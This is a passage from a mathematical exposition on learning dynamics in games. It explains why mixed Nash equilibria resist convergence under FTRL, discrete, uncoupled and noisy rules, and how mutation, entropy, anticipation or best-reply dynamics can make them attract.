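These rules have trouble with mixed equilibria because each player is indifferent between the actions they mix. If the first child in Matching Pennies shows heads 70% of the time while the second plays 50–50, the first child's totals for heads and tails grow at the same rate. The first child therefore stays at 70% until the second starts to exploit the error.

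### Follow the regularized leader

The exponential formula is the solution of a maximisation problem. At every moment, the player chooses the mixed strategy that maximises

$$\sum_h x_{ih}y_{ih} - \sum_h x_{ih}\ln x_{ih}.$$

Without the second term, the player would always choose whichever strategy has done best so far. The second term is an entropy penalty, which is lowest at equal probabilities and keeps the player from reacting too sharply. Allowing other convex penalties gives the family of rules called follow the regularized leader (FTRL).

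*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* proves that the penalty makes no difference to the instability of mixed equilibria. A player's totals grow at rates that depend only on the other players' strategies, and those depend only on the other players' totals. So

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y_{ih}}\left(\frac{dy_{ih}}{dt}\right) = 0,$$

and the flow preserves volume in the space of totals, whatever the game and the penalty. Adding the same amount to all of a player's totals leaves the strategy unchanged, so the proof uses differences between totals. The earlier volume argument then rules out asymptotic stability for any interior equilibrium.

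A quadratic penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, behaves differently near the boundary. With two strategies, the player uses the first with probability

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(y_1 - y_2),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In Matching Pennies, this gives dx/dt = 2y − 1 and dy/dt = 1 − 2x, where x and y are again the probabilities of heads. Paths that stay inside the square are perfect circles around the centre.

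The entropy penalty is steep, meaning its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so no finite lead in cumulative payoffs can eliminate a strategy. The quadratic penalty isn't steep, and a lead of 1 is enough to make a player with two strategies choose a pure one. A lead of 5 produces the same pure strategy, but the player will take longer to start mixing again if the lead shrinks. Under the quadratic penalty, strategies can therefore disappear and return, and the player's current strategy alone doesn't determine what happens next.

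This matters for equilibria in which players leave some strategies unused. With a steep penalty, faces are invariant, so we can delete the unused strategies and apply the volume argument to the smaller game, as we did for the replicator equation. With a non-steep penalty, paths can leave a face, so the proof needs another step, which assumes that the equilibrium is quasi-strict. In almost all games, every equilibrium is. Near such an equilibrium, each unused strategy earns less than those in use by at least a fixed amount c, so its total payoff falls behind theirs at a rate of at least c. Because the penalty's slope is bounded, the unused strategy's probability reaches zero within a fixed time. If the equilibrium were asymptotically stable, nearby paths would therefore enter its face and stay there, and the volume argument would apply within the face.

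The partly mixed equilibrium of the 3×2 game shows how fast this can happen. At that equilibrium, the first row earns 3 and the other two earn 4. Under the quadratic penalty, a strategy's probability changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use. For the first row, that rate is 3 − 11/3 = −2/3. If player 1 starts near the equilibrium with a 5% chance of playing the first row, that chance reaches zero after about 0.075 units of time. Play then follows an ellipse around the equilibrium on the side of the prism without that row. Under the replicator equation, the first row's probability would keep shrinking without reaching zero, but the equilibrium would still fail to attract nearby play for the same reason.

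In almost all games, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) dynamics. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under many FTRL rules.

### Learning in discrete steps

Real learners and computer programs update in steps. In Matching Pennies, let z and w be the two players' log-ratios of heads to tails, and let both players update at the same time with step size η. Near the centre, the advantage of heads is approximately w for the first player and −z for the second, so

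$$z' = z + \eta w, \qquad w' = w - \eta z.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$z'^2 + w'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(z^2 + w^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about √(1+η²), where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 139 steps, or a little over two loops. If one player starts at 51% heads and the other at 50%, the swings reach 60% after about 470 steps. With steps ten times smaller, the distance still grows, but doubling takes about 13,900 steps.

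Further from the centre, play still moves outwards. The product V of the four shares is constant along each path of the replicator equation, and in log-ratio coordinates its level curves enclose convex regions. A discrete step follows the tangent to one of these curves, so it lands outside the curve and V falls. V can't level off at a positive value, because it would then keep falling by at least some fixed amount per step. So V goes to zero and play approaches the boundary. In 2018, James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved that discrete-time FTRL moves away from interior equilibria in zero-sum games generally.

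Simultaneous steps also expand area. In Matching Pennies, each step multiplies the area of a small region in log-ratio coordinates by 1 + 16η²V. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) uses volume expansion to show that play leaves any moderate range around the equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games, although its theorem doesn't cover standard Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Shrinking the steps over time also slows the escape from equilibrium but doesn't reverse it. In the linear approximation, if step t has size 1/√t, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of exactly √(T+1) after T steps. If step t has size 1/t, the distance still grows but never quite doubles.

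The order of the updates matters too. Hofbauer proposed letting players take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new strategy:

$$z' = z + \eta w, \qquad w' = w - \eta z'.$$

Each half of this update changes one coordinate by an amount that depends only on the other, so neither half changes area. Near the centre, the quantity z² + ηzw + w² stays constant, so play follows a slightly tilted ellipse without drifting outwards. Hofbauer's version multiplies the shares by payoffs instead of exponentials and also preserves volume. In his simulations of Dawkins' battle of the sexes, the states appeared to lie on smooth closed curves. He advised against using standard numerical solvers for the replicator equation because they don't keep its conserved quantities constant. A spiral in a simulation may therefore come from the solver rather than the game.

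If the players update in turn, the outward drift disappears, but the equilibrium doesn't attract nearby strategies. The alternating update preserves volume, so the earlier argument still applies.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Under all these rules, a player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call such rules uncoupled in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, and show that this restriction on information is enough to prevent general convergence, even if players don't try to raise their payoffs.

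"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers smooth, deterministic differential equations and requires all eigenvalues at the equilibrium to have negative real parts. It shows that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium and payoffs very close to those of Jordan's game.

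After we swap the labels on the second child's coin, each child in Jordan's game wants to differ from the next. Let child i earn $a_i$ for showing heads against tails, 1 for showing tails against heads, and nothing for a match. In the only equilibrium, child 1 shows heads with probability

$$\frac{a_3}{1+a_3}.$$

This depends only on child 3's payoffs, because child 1's mixture has to keep child 3 indifferent.

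If all three numbers are 1, everyone plays 50–50. If $a_3$ rises to 1.1, child 1's equilibrium probability becomes 52.4%, and the others stay at 50%. A rule that converges to equilibrium must rest at this new point. But child 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave child 1 at 52.4% in the original game when the others play 50–50. The same holds for any probability near 50%. A small change in child 1's own probability therefore doesn't affect child 1's rate of adjustment, and the corresponding diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The other two diagonal entries are zero for the same reason, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

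The replicator equation has the same zeros on the diagonal, but here they follow from what the players know, not from a particular formula. The instability theorem covers only a particular kind of dynamics, but it applies to every mixed equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell's result covers far more rules, but it shows only that each rule fails in some game. An uncoupled rule may still converge in a special class of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

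Hart and Mas-Colell also note that some uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal, and that others stay close to Nash equilibria most of the time without converging. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random rules, some of which do converge to approximate equilibria with probability 1.

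### Limits on any deterministic rule

Letting players use everybody's payoffs does not guarantee that they converge to equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled and considers any continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current profile and rests at every Nash equilibrium. Its definition of convergence requires a function that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. The paper proves that no such rule meets this definition in the following game.

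| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is full of ties, and its equilibria form a closed loop of six edges, through the profiles (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and back to (1,1). The obstacle is topological. The strategy space has no holes, so we can span the loop with a surface, like a soap film on a wire ring. If the rule converged in the required sense, it would eventually carry the whole surface into a thin tube around the loop. It would do this without tearing the surface or moving its rim, since the rim consists of equilibria. But no surface inside a thin tube can span the loop. (Milionis and colleagues give a more technical proof, based on an invariant called the Conley index.)

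Non-degenerate games don't have this problem. For any such game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that moves play straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total that players could gain by switching to best replies. The rule converges, but it hardly counts as learning because somebody has to find the equilibrium first. The instability theorem, by contrast, also applies to non-degenerate games.

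Aiming for approximate equilibria doesn't always avoid the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility result to profiles from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The extended result holds for a set of games with positive measure, including non-degenerate ones. But it rules out only dynamics that meet a strong condition, that they can settle at every approximate equilibrium and nowhere else.

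For non-degenerate games, the main obstacle may be computational. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that if players could always compute the next move of a convergent rule in polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. If P equaled PPAD, all of these problems would have fast algorithms, which researchers consider unlikely.

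The difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't directly imply the conjecture, because a rule might need exponentially many steps even if each step is easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, two families of convergent rules are hard to compute. One of these families includes the rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium. They also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the general conjecture.

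### Noise

Learners rarely observe payoffs exactly. Suppose that random shocks with variance σ² per unit of time hit each player's log-ratio in Matching Pennies. The shocks average zero, but they still push play outwards, for the same reason as discrete steps do: the level curves of V enclose convex regions, so a random move tends to end up further out. On average, −ln V rises at the rate

$$\sigma^2\,\bigl[x(1-x) + y(1-y)\bigr],$$

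which is positive everywhere inside the square. Near the centre, the mean squared distance from equilibrium grows by about 2σ² per unit of time. With σ = 0.1, players who start exactly at the equilibrium typically swing as far as 60% after about 8 units of time, a little more than one loop.

*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler zero-sum game in which each player chooses any real number. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium. With noise, the mean squared distance from the equilibrium grows without limit, and the expected time until play gets closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite. The paper contrasts this with games where each player's own payoff function pulls that player back, in which noise prevents exact convergence but play stays concentrated around the equilibrium. Finite games can't have this pull,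 because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, add noise to the totals in FTRL. They show that in any finite game, however small the noise, each player comes within any chosen distance of a pure strategy in finite time, and does so repeatedly. If play converges, the limit must be a pure Nash equilibrium, so play never converges in a game without one. A point attracts nearby play with high probability if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. They also show that Ritzberger and Weibull's criterion for faces still holds with noise.

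This doesn't mean that players soon become predictable, because the upper bound on the waiting time is extremely large when the noise is weak. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, play drifts towards the boundary on average and takes infinite expected time to return, though individual paths may come back. No face smaller than the whole strategy space attracts play in these games, so players are likely to keep switching between nearly pure strategies without settling on any of them.

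The way noise enters a model can reverse the outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, noise in what players observe averages out, and defection wins in the long run. In a biological model by Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris, noise instead affects how fast each strategy's users multiply. Random variation with variance σ² lowers a strategy's long-run growth rate by σ²/2, so cooperators take over if the variance for defectors exceeds the variance for cooperators by more than 2.

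Imhof studies this biological model for a single population in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2005). If the population has a mixed ESS and the noise is not too strong, the population spends most of its time near that ESS. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2, C = 4 and σ = 0.1, his bound implies that in the long run the share of Hawks is within 10 percentage points of one half at least 87% of the time. The feedback that stabilises the mixture in a single population also counteracts the noise.

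Partial feedback also adds noise. Players often see only the payoff of the strategy they used and have to estimate the rest. A common method divides the observed payoff by the probability of playing that strategy and estimates the payoffs of all other strategies as zero. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy when a strategy's probability is small. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that strict equilibria still attract nearby play with high probability under such conditions, while mixed equilibria do not.

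### Low regret without convergence

A player can do well without ever learning the equilibrium. Regret measures how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. Under exponential weights with m strategies and totals that start at zero,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\sum_k e^{y_{ik}} = \sum_k x_{ik}\,u_i(k,x_{-i}) = u_i(x).$$

After time T, the player has therefore earned

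$$\int_0^T u_i(x)\,dt = \ln\sum_k e^{y_{ik}(T)} - \ln m \;\ge\; \max_k y_{ik}(T) - \ln m.$$

Regret compares a player's total payoff with what the best fixed strategy would have earned, and it never exceeds ln m, whatever the other players do. In Matching Pennies this bound is about 0.69. After 100 units of time, a player has therefore earned at most 0.007 less per unit than by always showing heads or always showing tails, even though play is no closer to the equilibrium than at the start. FTRL rules with other bounded penalties have similar guarantees.

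In two-player zero-sum games, if both players have low regret, their average strategies must move towards equilibrium, though their current strategies can move away from it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who update in discrete steps after drawing pure strategies at random. With probability 1, their average strategies approach the set of approximate equilibria while their current strategies approach the boundary of the strategy space.

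In other games, low regret guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of pure profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player could gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. The averages may never settle, as in Shapley's game. *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* points out that some two-player games have coarse correlated equilibria in which players use only strictly dominated strategies, which no player would choose in a Nash equilibrium.

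## Changes to the dynamics that make mixed equilibria attract

The instability theorem holds because the growth of a population's log-ratios doesn't depend on its own shares. If a change to the equation introduces that dependence, volume can shrink and the proof fails, although a mixed equilibrium may still not attract nearby states.

### Speeds that depend on average payoff

Suppose population i moves at a speed $a_i$ that depends on its own average payoff. The log-ratios then follow

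$$\frac{dz_{ih}}{dt} = a_i(u_i(x))\,\bigl[u_i(h,x_{-i})-u_i(0,x_{-i})\bigr].$$

The speed depends on population i's shares, although the bracket doesn't. A small increase in $z_{ih}$ changes the average payoff at the rate $x_{ih}[u_i(h,x_{-i})-u_i(x)]$. Adding up the effects on all log-ratios gives the divergence, the sum over populations of $a_i'(u_i)$ times the variance of payoffs within the population. Ritzberger and Weibull use this formula to extend the theorem to speeds that never fall as average payoff rises.

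In 1982, John Maynard Smith proposed a version in which the speed does fall. It adds a constant C to all payoffs to keep them positive, then divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff. A given payoff difference therefore changes strategy shares faster in a population with a low average payoff. Weibull derives both versions from imitation. Maynard Smith's version arises, for example, if people reconsider their strategies at a constant rate and copy each strategy with a probability proportional to its share times its payoff.

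With $a_i(u) = 1/(C+u)$, the divergence is minus the sum of the populations' payoff variances, each divided by $(C+u_i)^2$. Volume therefore shrinks wherever payoffs differ within a population. In Matching Pennies, the average payoffs are u = (2x−1)(2y−1) in the first population and −u in the second. The product V of the four shares, which is constant under the standard equation, now changes at the rate

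$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V = \frac{4u^2}{C^2-u^2}.$$

This rate is positive except on the two lines where one population is evenly split, and paths cross those lines without stopping. Every interior path therefore spirals in to the centre. If we multiply by C + u and C − u instead of dividing, the rate becomes −4u² and paths spiral outwards.

The inward spiral is slow because payoff variance is zero at the equilibrium and tiny near it. If r is a small distance from the centre, averaging over a loop gives

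$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx -\frac{r^3}{C^2}.$$

With C = 2, the distance takes about 600 units of time, or 48 loops, to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The next halving takes 2,400 units.

Hofbauer states that the equilibria of constant-sum games attract globally under Maynard Smith's equation. Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal wins and losses is an exception. If both populations start with the same shares, their average payoffs stay at zero, so their speeds never change and they move around a closed curve. The paths are also the same as under the standard equation when all players have the same payoff function, because all populations then have the same speed.

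Changing the speeds can't turn a saddle into an attractor. At an interior equilibrium, all strategies in a population earn the same payoff, so a small change in their shares leaves the population's average payoff unchanged. The diagonal entries of the log-ratio Jacobian are still zero there, so the eigenvalues still add up to zero. Hofbauer notes that in two-player games the new eigenvalues are a positive multiple of the old ones.

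Therefore, only equilibria with purely imaginary eigenvalues can become attracting, and not all of them do. When each player has three strategies and C is large, the slow escape that Hofbauer found under the standard equation can outweigh the contraction. In one such case, he expects populations to approach a doughnut-shaped surface around the equilibrium.

### Mutation

Mutation has a stronger effect. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation*, add a term $M(c_{ih}-x_{ih})$ to the replicator equation. Individuals then abandon their strategies at rate M and adopt new ones in fixed proportions $c_{ih}$, whatever the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, with mutation at rate μ and mutants evenly split, the equations are

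$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx}{dt} &= x(1-x)(4y-2)+\mu\left(\tfrac12-x\right), \\
\frac{dy}{dt} &= -y(1-y)(4x-2)+\mu\left(\tfrac12-y\right).
\end{aligned}$$

At the centre, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -\mu & 1 \\ -1 & -\mu \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −μ ± i. If μ is 0.01, small deviations halve every 69 units of time, or about 11 loops, however close the populations already are to equilibrium. The mutation terms also make V rise everywhere except at the centre, so every path converges there, including those that start on the edges.

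Mutation breaks two steps of the instability proof. Faces are no longer invariant, because mutation reintroduces absent strategies. Volume also shrinks, since mutation in population i adds

$$-M\Bigl(\sum_h \frac{c_{ih}}{x_{ih}} - 1\Bigr)$$

to the divergence in log-ratio coordinates. This is always negative, because the $c_{ih}$ add up to 1 and every $x_{ih}$ is below 1.

If the mutants' proportions differ from the equilibrium's, the rest point moves. For example, if 90% of mutants in both populations of Matching Pennies show heads and μ is 0.1, the rest point has about 54% heads in the first population and 46% in the second. Bauer and colleagues prove that at any such rest point, no strategy earns more than M above its population's average. Any limit of these rest points as M goes to zero is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

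If an equilibrium is regular, meaning that its Jacobian has no zero eigenvalue, some rest points of the dynamics with mutation converge to it as the mutation rate goes to zero, whatever the proportions of mutants playing each strategy. In degenerate games, the limit can depend on those proportions. For example, suppose a player in a game like Matching Pennies has two identical ways of showing tails. Both earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't change the ratio between them, and mutation alone determines how the population divides between the two.

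A rest point near a strict equilibrium attracts, but if an equilibrium has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the nearby rest points are unstable once mutation is rare enough. Rare mutation therefore cannot stabilize a saddle. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, suppose one third of mutants use A, so that the mixed equilibrium stays where it is. Its eigenvalues become 2/3 − μ and −2/3 − μ, and it attracts only if μ exceeds 2/3. At such rates, mutation influences the dynamics as much as the payoffs do. Bauer and colleagues show that every game has a single, attracting rest point at high enough mutation rates, but this point approaches the strategy proportions among mutants as the rate increases.

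For Matching Pennies, Bauer and colleagues state that the nearby rest points attract for any mutant proportions, and leave the proof to a later paper. We can check this with the Jacobian for the shares. In this game, the diagonal entries from the replicator equation sum to zero at every state, so the trace is −2μ wherever the rest point lies. The determinant is close to 1 when μ is small, so both eigenvalues have negative real parts. In other games with purely imaginary eigenvalues, moving the rest point can raise some real parts by as much as mutation lowers them. Bauer and colleagues leave open which equilibria attract in general.

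Even when mutation does stabilise an equilibrium, Hofbauer warns that it may attract only a small neighbourhood. Take one of his slowly unstable equilibria with three strategies per player, where the squared size ρ of a rotation grows at the rate aρ². If mutation leaves the equilibrium in place, this becomes

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho\,(a\rho-2\mu).$$

With a = 1 and μ = 0.001, only rotations smaller than about 0.045 shrink.

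Weak mutation is also hard to detect. At μ = 0.001, small loops in Matching Pennies shrink by only 0.6% per cycle. Bauer and colleagues point out that a real population slowly approaching a rest point can therefore look periodic in a short study.

### Entropy and forgetting

A learning rule can have a similar effect if it rewards players for randomising. Suppose player i values strategy h at its payoff minus $\tau\ln x_{ih}$, so that a strategy gains appeal as its probability falls. On average, this adds τ times the entropy of the player's mixed strategy to their payoff. The log-ratios then follow

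$$\frac{dz_{ih}}{dt} = u_i(h,x_{-i})-u_i(0,x_{-i})-\tau z_{ih}.$$

The same equation describes a player who uses exponential weights but gradually forgets past payoffs, so the running totals decay at rate τ. Each log-ratio now contributes −τ to the divergence, and the eigenvalues in Matching Pennies are −τ ± i.

Follow the regularized leader also uses an entropy penalty, but mixed equilibria remain unstable under it because the penalty is fixed while cumulative payoffs can grow without limit. Here the entropy term applies to the payoff at each moment, so its influence doesn't fade.

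However, this change biases the rest point away from the Nash equilibrium. The payoff difference between two strategies there must equal τ times their log-ratio, so a player uses one strategy more than another only if it earns more. In Dawkins' battle of the sexes with τ = 1, coy females must earn more than fast ones to remain a large majority, which requires more philanderers. At the rest point, only 44% of males are faithful and 81% of females are coy. With τ = 0.1, about 60% of males are faithful, much closer to the equilibrium value of 62.5%, but deviations die out more slowly.

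Bauer and colleagues note that a model of Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also leads to the replicator equation with a term that resembles mutation.

### Memory and anticipation

Mutation and entropy generally move the rest point away from the Nash equilibrium. Players can avoid this shift if they respond to changes in payoffs, because payoffs stop changing at a rest point. To do this, they need variables besides their current strategies, such as running averages or forecasts. Theorists call the resulting models higher-order dynamics.

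Extra variables alone are not enough. In the second-order replicator dynamics of Laraki and Mertikopoulos, payoffs determine the acceleration of the scores behind each player's strategy instead of their velocity. For the first player in Matching Pennies, this means

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = 4y-2,$$

and the second player's equations have the same form. No variable appears in its own equation, so the flow preserves volume in the larger space of z, s and their counterparts for the second player. At the equilibrium, the eigenvalues are (±1 ± i)/√2, and some deviations grow at a rate of about 0.71. Players who accumulate payoffs in this way react mostly to old information, which makes them overshoot more than under the standard equation.

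Laraki and Mertikopoulos show that only pure profiles can attract in a wide class of such models, including second-order versions of the replicator equation. These models do have the advantage of eliminating weakly dominated strategies, such as fighting in the Entry Deterrence Game, which can survive under the standard replicator equation.

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of higher-order rule. Each player follows the replicator equation but adds a correction to the payoffs, based on how current payoffs differ from a running average. The correction vanishes if payoffs stay constant. The rule is still uncoupled, because each player uses only their own payoffs.

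A simple rule of this kind works in Matching Pennies. Let p be the first player's running average of the advantage of heads, and let the player respond to the current advantage plus its excess over p:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (4y-2)+\bigl[(4y-2)-p\bigr], \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = (4y-2)-p.$$

The second player does the same. The four eigenvalues are

$$-\tfrac12 \pm i\left(1\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

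so all small deviations die out at a rate of ½, and the rest point is exactly the Nash equilibrium. If the advantage of heads is rising, the player acts as though it were already higher, which offsets the usual delay.

The running averages make volume shrink. Each average p discounts old payoffs, so p appears with a minus sign in its own equation and contributes −1 to the divergence. The scores in Laraki and Mertikopoulos's model do not discount old payoffs.

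The same rule stabilises the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors between two populations when each player's payoff from a tie is 0.3. Under the standard equation, some small deviations from this equilibrium spiral outwards at a rate of 0.1, whereas with anticipation all small deviations shrink at a rate of at least 0.22. But at the saddle of the coordination game, anticipation raises the fastest growth rate of deviations from 2/3 to 1, because when both populations are moving towards A, players who anticipate this move there faster.

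Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any fully mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, including this saddle, some rule of their general form nevertheless stabilises it. The condition is that small deviations from equilibrium always change some payoff differences to first order, which is true in almost all finite games. Their proof treats each player as a controller who sees only part of a system and must help stabilise all of it. Play that starts near the equilibrium then converges exponentially, even if payoffs change slightly. A version of the result covers players who observe only the payoffs they receive.

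Stabilising the saddle comes at a price. Suppose a deviation grows like $e^{st}$. Player i's correction then multiplies the payoff signal by some factor $K_i(s)$, and the growth rate must satisfy

$$s^2 = \tfrac49\,K_1(s)\,K_2(s).$$

At s = 0, both factors equal 1 because constant payoffs produce no correction, so the right-hand side is larger. For large s, the factors level off and the left-hand side is larger. If the players' auxiliary variables are stable, the factors vary continuously in between, so the two sides are equal at some positive s and the corresponding deviation grows. Only auxiliary variables that are unstable on their own can prevent this.

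Toonsi and Shamma likewise find that some mixed equilibria can be stabilised only with unstable auxiliary variables. They connect the stability of these variables to whether a player eventually finds the best reply to opponents whose behaviour settles down, a basic test of sensible learning. A rule that stabilises every mixed equilibrium may therefore have to perform poorly against such opponents.

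No single rule works for all games. Toonsi and Shamma construct two games that differ in who interacts with whom, and show that no higher-order rule meeting their mild assumptions is locally stable at the fully mixed equilibria of both. The rule's parameters must therefore suit the game, even though each player uses only their own payoffs once play begins. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result applies to uncoupled rules without auxiliary variables. Toonsi and Shamma cite earlier work in which anticipation led uncoupled players to the mixed equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

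Computer scientists use a discrete form of anticipation called optimistic updating. Each player forecasts that the latest change in payoffs will repeat itself. Near the centre of Matching Pennies, with step size η and with z⁻ and w⁻ as the previous values, this gives

$$z' = z+\eta\,(2w-w^-), \qquad w' = w-\eta\,(2z-z^-).$$

If η is below ½, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks at each step by the factor

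$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}.$$

With η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium halves in about 137 steps. Under ordinary simultaneous updates with the same step size, it doubles in about 139 steps. The inward effect of the forecasts is therefore about twice as strong as the outward effect of the discrete steps.

Optimistic updates also converge to any isolated interior equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if they start close enough to it. All the eigenvalues there are imaginary, so every small deviation is a combination of rotations like the one in Matching Pennies, and each rotation shrinks if the steps are small enough. At a saddle, optimistic updates fail for the same reason as the continuous rule.

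### Best replies and direct comparisons

Imitation spreads only strategies that are already in use. If people can also work out which strategies would pay more, play can converge without forecasts or mutation. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study this for a class they call stable games. In these games, when some people switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt never improve by more than the payoffs of those they abandon. If F(x) lists the payoffs of all strategies at state x, the condition is

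$$(y-x)\cdot\bigl(F(y)-F(x)\bigr) \le 0 \qquad \text{for all states } x \text{ and } y.$$

Single-population games with an interior ESS are stable, as are many models of traffic congestion. With separate populations, however, Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the condition can hold only with equality. When two populations change their strategies, reversing one population's change reverses the sign of the left-hand side, so if it is negative for some changes, it is positive for others. For two players, the only stable games are zero-sum games, apart from payoff amounts that depend only on the opponent's strategy.

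Matching Pennies shows why the best-response dynamics converge in these games. Suppose people reconsider at rate 1 and switch to the current best reply. When y is above one half, dx/dt = 1 − x, and when y is below one half, dx/dt = −x. The share x now appears in its own equation with a minus sign. The populations still circle the centre, but the total that they could gain by switching to best replies is

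$$G = |2x-1|+|2y-1|,$$

and it falls at a rate of exactly 100% per unit of time. The loops become smaller and faster. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that G falls at least this fast in every stable game, so the set of equilibria attracts every path.

Convergence doesn't require people to find the best reply. Under the Smith dynamic, named after the transport researcher Michael Smith, people compare their strategy with another and switch at a rate proportional to the gain, if there is one. In Matching Pennies this gives

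$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \begin{cases} (1-x)(4y-2) & \text{if } y\ge\tfrac12, \\ x(4y-2) & \text{if } y<\tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

If most of the population already shows heads, few people are left to switch to heads, while many can switch away. The replicator equation instead has the factor x(1−x) in both directions, because a switch requires somebody to imitate as well as somebody to switch. Removing the need for somebody to imitate is a small change, but it is enough to make the centre attract. A path that starts 0.1 from the centre takes about 6 units of time, just under two loops, to come within 0.05 of it.

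Hofbauer and Sandholm also cover the logit dynamic, in which people who reconsider choose each strategy with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). It has the same rest points as the entropy-adjusted replicator equation. Every stable game has exactly one such rest point, and it attracts all paths.

Adopting strategies that earn more than average doesn't guarantee convergence even in stable games. In an example from Hofbauer and Sandholm, a single population plays Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal wins and losses. People adopt a strategy at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average, but at a much lower rate if the strategy it beats is earning well above average. From many starting states, the population enters a permanent cycle. The convergence results rule this out by requiring, roughly, that the rate at which people adopt a strategy doesn't depend systematically on the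 payoffs of other strategies.

Outside stable games, even best replies can lead away from a mixed equilibrium, as they do in the coordination game and in Shapley's game.
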